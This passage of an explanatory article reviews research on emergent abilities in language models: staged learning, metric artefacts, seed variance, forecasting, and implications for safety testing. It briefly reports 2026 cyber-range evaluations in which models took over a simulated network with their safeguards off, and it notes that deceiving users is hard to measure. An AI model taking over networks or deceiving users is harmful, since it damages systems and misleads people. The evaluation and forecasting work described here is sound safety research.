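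Syntactic attention helps one later ability appear, but the same experiments provide evidence that it also competes with another strategy. Under the penalty, the loss had a separate early drop at about step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning that other strategy. Lifting the penalty well before then let syntactic attention form sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it much later left the model without the spike, and lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models.

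The benefit of a brief penalty is small. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest test loss at step 100,000, which biases the comparison in its favor. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

BERT's change was large enough to show up in the overall loss. Most abilities affect too few tokens for that, and looking for them one at a time requires knowing what to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead search for groups of examples that improve at the same moment. Their method has three steps:

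1. Choose a set of directions in which the weights can move, favouring those along which the slope of the loss changes fastest.
2. For each example, estimate how much the movement along each direction changed its loss. If the slope is −0.5 and the weights moved by 0.1, the change is about −0.05. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.)
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives one curve for each example and direction, and group the examples whose curves look alike.

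The first test of this method used a three-layer transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer's digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, because the model learns these at different times, but it didn't separate digits that need a carry from those that don't. In the group with the most carries, 51 per cent of the digits had one, which is close to chance, since a carry reaches the tens or hundreds digit a little under half the time. Splitting the loss by direction before grouping produced a group in which 97 per cent of the digits had a carry.

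The average loss flattened at about step 1,000. Of the groups from the new method, 36 per cent had their sharpest change after that, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One such group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

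The addition result is more convincing than the English one because the task determines which digits need a carry, whereas the researchers chose the English labels partly by reading the examples. A sudden change along one direction doesn't always produce a sudden gain in ability. Movement along another direction can raise the loss on the same example at the same time, so the model's predictions may improve gradually or not at all. The method also takes a lot of computation, and the researchers have used it only on small models.

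### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that hidden jumps of this kind account for the whole loss curve. It assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a model has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

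Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of the examples proportional to k^−(α+1), and each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples it helps with. After a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to n^−α. This is a power law, the smooth shape researchers find when they plot the average loss of language models against model size or data.

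Michaud and colleagues built a task that works this way by combining 500 separate parity problems, with each input specifying which problem to solve. They set α to 0.4, so the most common problem makes up about 35 per cent of the examples. As in other parity tasks, solving a problem lowers its loss from ln 2 to zero. If the time to learn a problem is inversely proportional to its frequency, and the most common one takes 1,000 steps, we get the following schedule.

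| Problem | Share of examples | Step at which it is learned | Fall in average loss | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35% | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10th | 1.4% | 25,000 | 0.0095 | 0.18 |
| 100th | 0.055% | 631,000 | 0.0004 | 0.045 |

Between the 10th and the 100th problem, the average loss falls by about three quarters in 90 separate drops. The largest drop is only 0.008 nats, so the curve would look smooth on an ordinary plot. But the loss on the 50th problem alone would show a long plateau and then a sudden improvement.

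The networks in their experiments, which weren't transformers, behaved much like this. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different problems, and the average loss across problems followed a power law. The same held when the researchers varied the amount of data or the size of the network, although the results for size were noisier.

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia language models on about 10 million individual tokens. In the first six models, average loss fell by about 6 per cent with each doubling of size. For some tokens, the loss dropped all at once at a particular size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting tokens in this larger group depends on several quanta, or discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, much as a person's height depends on many genes.

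A gradual curve may be the average of many sudden gains, but this theory is hard to test on text because the curve could also come from gradual learning. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks and suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel, not one after another.

### Jumps from one model size to the next

Wei and colleagues define emergence by comparing separate models at the end of training. One of their main examples is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero, and performance jumped at 13 billion weights. In Google's LaMDA models, the jump on the same test came at 68 billion.

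The scale at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. Early guesses about what a task requires can also be wrong. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the changes they had suggested.

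According to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), performance on some tasks jumps between finished models of different sizes but improves gradually over the training of a single model.

### Does the metric create the jump?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

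| Accuracy per token (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

If per-token accuracy on ten-token answers improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 across a series of models, the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, but the exact-match score stays near zero for the first few models and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 200 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has an 82 per cent chance of scoring exactly zero.

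Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains depend on how performance is measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly, for example by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

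Schaeffer and colleagues then found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This suggests that the metrics play a large part, but a count of how researchers scored the tasks doesn't show that every one of those abilities would look gradual under another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this directly for the LaMDA models on BIG-Bench. When they scored the models' probabilities instead, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

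Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent tasks, cross-entropy loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation of the sudden gains, partly because it doesn't predict the model size at which scores will start to rise.

Later work found that some thresholds remain even under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance on both began to improve only once a model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain value. This was true of accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. But such a threshold doesn't imply a sudden jump, because performance can rise slowly after the model passes it.

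A program with nine correct lines out of ten usually doesn't work, so exact match is the right test for many purposes, even though it hides partial progress. Someone who needs a working program still experiences a sudden gain, so the metric objection is best understood as a claim about what changes inside the models.

### What the objection doesn't touch

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and their argument doesn't undermine most of the results on staged learning. Those results usually rest on plateaus in the cross-entropy loss, which is the kind of continuous, token-by-token measure that Schaeffer's group recommends. When a model's loss stays at ln 20 for thousands of steps and then falls almost to zero, a harsh metric can't explain the sudden drop. The same is true of the plateaus in the Markov-chain and grammar tasks. Chen and colleagues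 also found that BERT's jump in grammar remained when they used continuous metrics.

Results based on accuracy need more care. Each Alchemy answer is a single token, so there is no p^10 effect, but accuracy counts only the model's top choice, which could make each rise look steeper than it was. This seems much less likely to explain several plateaus at heights that follow from the number of remaining candidates.

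This evidence doesn't support the claims about model size, because a real jump during a small transformer's training doesn't show that GPT-3's arithmetic ability jumped between two model sizes.

### The luck of the seed

Chance can also produce a jump across sizes when researchers train only one model at each size. Suppose the chance that a run acquires some ability is 10 per cent at the smallest of five sizes, and 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at the larger ones. One run at each size then has a 57 per cent chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success. Another set of five runs could put the jump at a different size.

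Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per model size, and then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

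The split between successful and failed runs appeared abruptly, though. No runs succeeded until the models reached three layers, or two heads per layer, and most still failed at that size. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a single run is likely to show it.

The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous quantity, so the scoring didn't cause the split. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but splits between seeds remain.

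Training hundreds of copies of larger models from scratch would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took existing open Qwen2.5 language models, replaced their final attention layer and output weights with random numbers, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up a tenth of the data, the 80 runs of the model with half a billion weights fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored around chance or better.

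A score near zero means the model didn't answer in the required format, so this split mainly reflects whether a run learned the test format. The runs also shared nearly all of their starting weights, so they are a limited substitute for separate models.

In one grammar experiment, models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can bark will run" becomes "Will the dog that can bark run?" A model that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would start with "Can". The training examples fitted both rules. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored about 70 per cent on new sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they always applied the wrong rule. In this experiment, more capacity made the models more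 consistent but did not determine which rule they learned.

Timing may explain some of the other splits. Baherwani and colleagues found that runs of the same size can acquire an ability at very different times, so some of the runs that count as failures might have acquired it with more training.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Once models have begun to improve at a task, researchers can often extrapolate their progress. This is difficult when every existing model performs at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and with more examples it appears in still weaker ones.

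They describe accuracy on a task with the formula

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss on its original training text, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast accuracy rises once it starts. E is the loss at which improvement begins. With D fine-tuning examples, this point follows

E = k(log D)^a + C,

where k, a and C are constants that they fit to the results. By fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data, they can see how E moves. They then extrapolate down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which predicts when an ordinary model will begin to improve.

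To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked its predictions against the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss on all four tests. They also measured how far ahead the method works by leaving out the later checkpoints. They expressed this as the training compute of the first model with the ability, divided by that of the strongest model used for the forecast.

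| Test | What it covers | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successful forecasts, though one later forecast for GSM8K narrowly missed the 0.1-nat limit. Snell and colleagues compare their results with OpenAI's forecasts, which reached 1,000 times ahead but were for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

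They also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to improve on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test this because the largest Llama 2 model, which solved 0.16 per cent of the problems, has 70 billion weights. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

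Forecasts for a single training run are newer. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different seeds. A forecast based only on the settings would predict that induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, appears at the same time in all 30. Howe instead based the forecast on when each model formed a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. This predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the run.

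In a second experiment, Howe used an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and prevented the models from developing induction. The simple rule still wrongly predicted induction in all ten runs. A stricter rule, which required a combination of signs, gave no false alarms and put the successful runs in perfect order.

This method comes closer to real forecasting than most progress measures do, because Howe recorded the predictions before the data existed. But it works only for a named ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, and so far only in small models.

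### Two jumps in 2026

Recent test results look like dramatic examples of emergence. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

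The other case comes from a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while both Astra models did so in every completed run. The Astra models had no human help, but they faced no active defenders, their safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

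These are large gains over a short time, but they don't show how quickly either ability developed during training. Each comparison is between different finished models, whose developers may have changed the data, training methods and amount of compute all at once. To find out whether either ability appeared suddenly, we'd need scores from a series of checkpoints of one model.

Both results also depend on completing a task, which can exaggerate a gradual improvement. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 4 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds in 74 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent in 97 per cent. This is a simplification, since a real agent can notice an error and try again, but it shows how success can go from rare to nearly certain without any new skill. The same model's scores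 of 70.3 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 show that results also depend on the test conditions.

There was also some warning of the cyber results. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network. A series of increasingly difficult tests can reveal progress that the hardest test misses.

### What sudden gains mean for safety tests

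Suppose an ability develops over 2,000 training steps and a developer tests the model every 10,000. There is a one in five chance that a test falls while the ability is developing. Otherwise, the model shows none of the ability on one test and all of it on the next, 10,000 steps later.

A sudden gain in ability matters less if nobody uses the model before the final round of tests, because those tests can still find the ability. The danger is greater if staff are already using intermediate checkpoints, or if the developer has planned its security around what the previous model could do. *Phase Transitions in Attention* makes the point about security planning: if models gain abilities without warning, a model could move into a more dangerous risk class before anyone has had the chance to prepare.

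Some researchers think this worry is overstated. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that we can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities, because the evidence shows larger models improving without suddenly gaining extra abilities. On this view, a developer with well-chosen metrics and enough test questions would be able to predict a dangerous ability before it emerged.

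Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that several scientists thought the metric argument didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. The splits between seeds support their view, since these splits remain under continuous metrics. One successful forecast for a model family also doesn't guarantee that the next run will behave the same way.

The practical difficulty is choosing the right measure beforehand, which Zucchet and colleagues also raise as a problem for progress measures. Counting wrong digits is an obvious choice for addition, but it's much less clear what partial progress towards deceiving a user would look like. The forecasting methods also don't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

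For abilities already identified, the two sides would probably recommend similar tests. These would include easier versions of the task and give credit for partial success, such as the number of steps completed in an attack. Training a smaller model several times with different seeds would show whether its result was typical. Fine-tuning could reveal abilities that are close to appearing, but a forecast that extends to four times the current compute would be of limited use if the next model used ten times as much.

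Warning signs inside the network would also have to appear early enough to be useful. If the 15 per cent lead in Howe's experiments carried over to a 100-day training run, developers would have about two weeks' notice. A developer who checked every 20 days would still miss the sign a quarter of the time.
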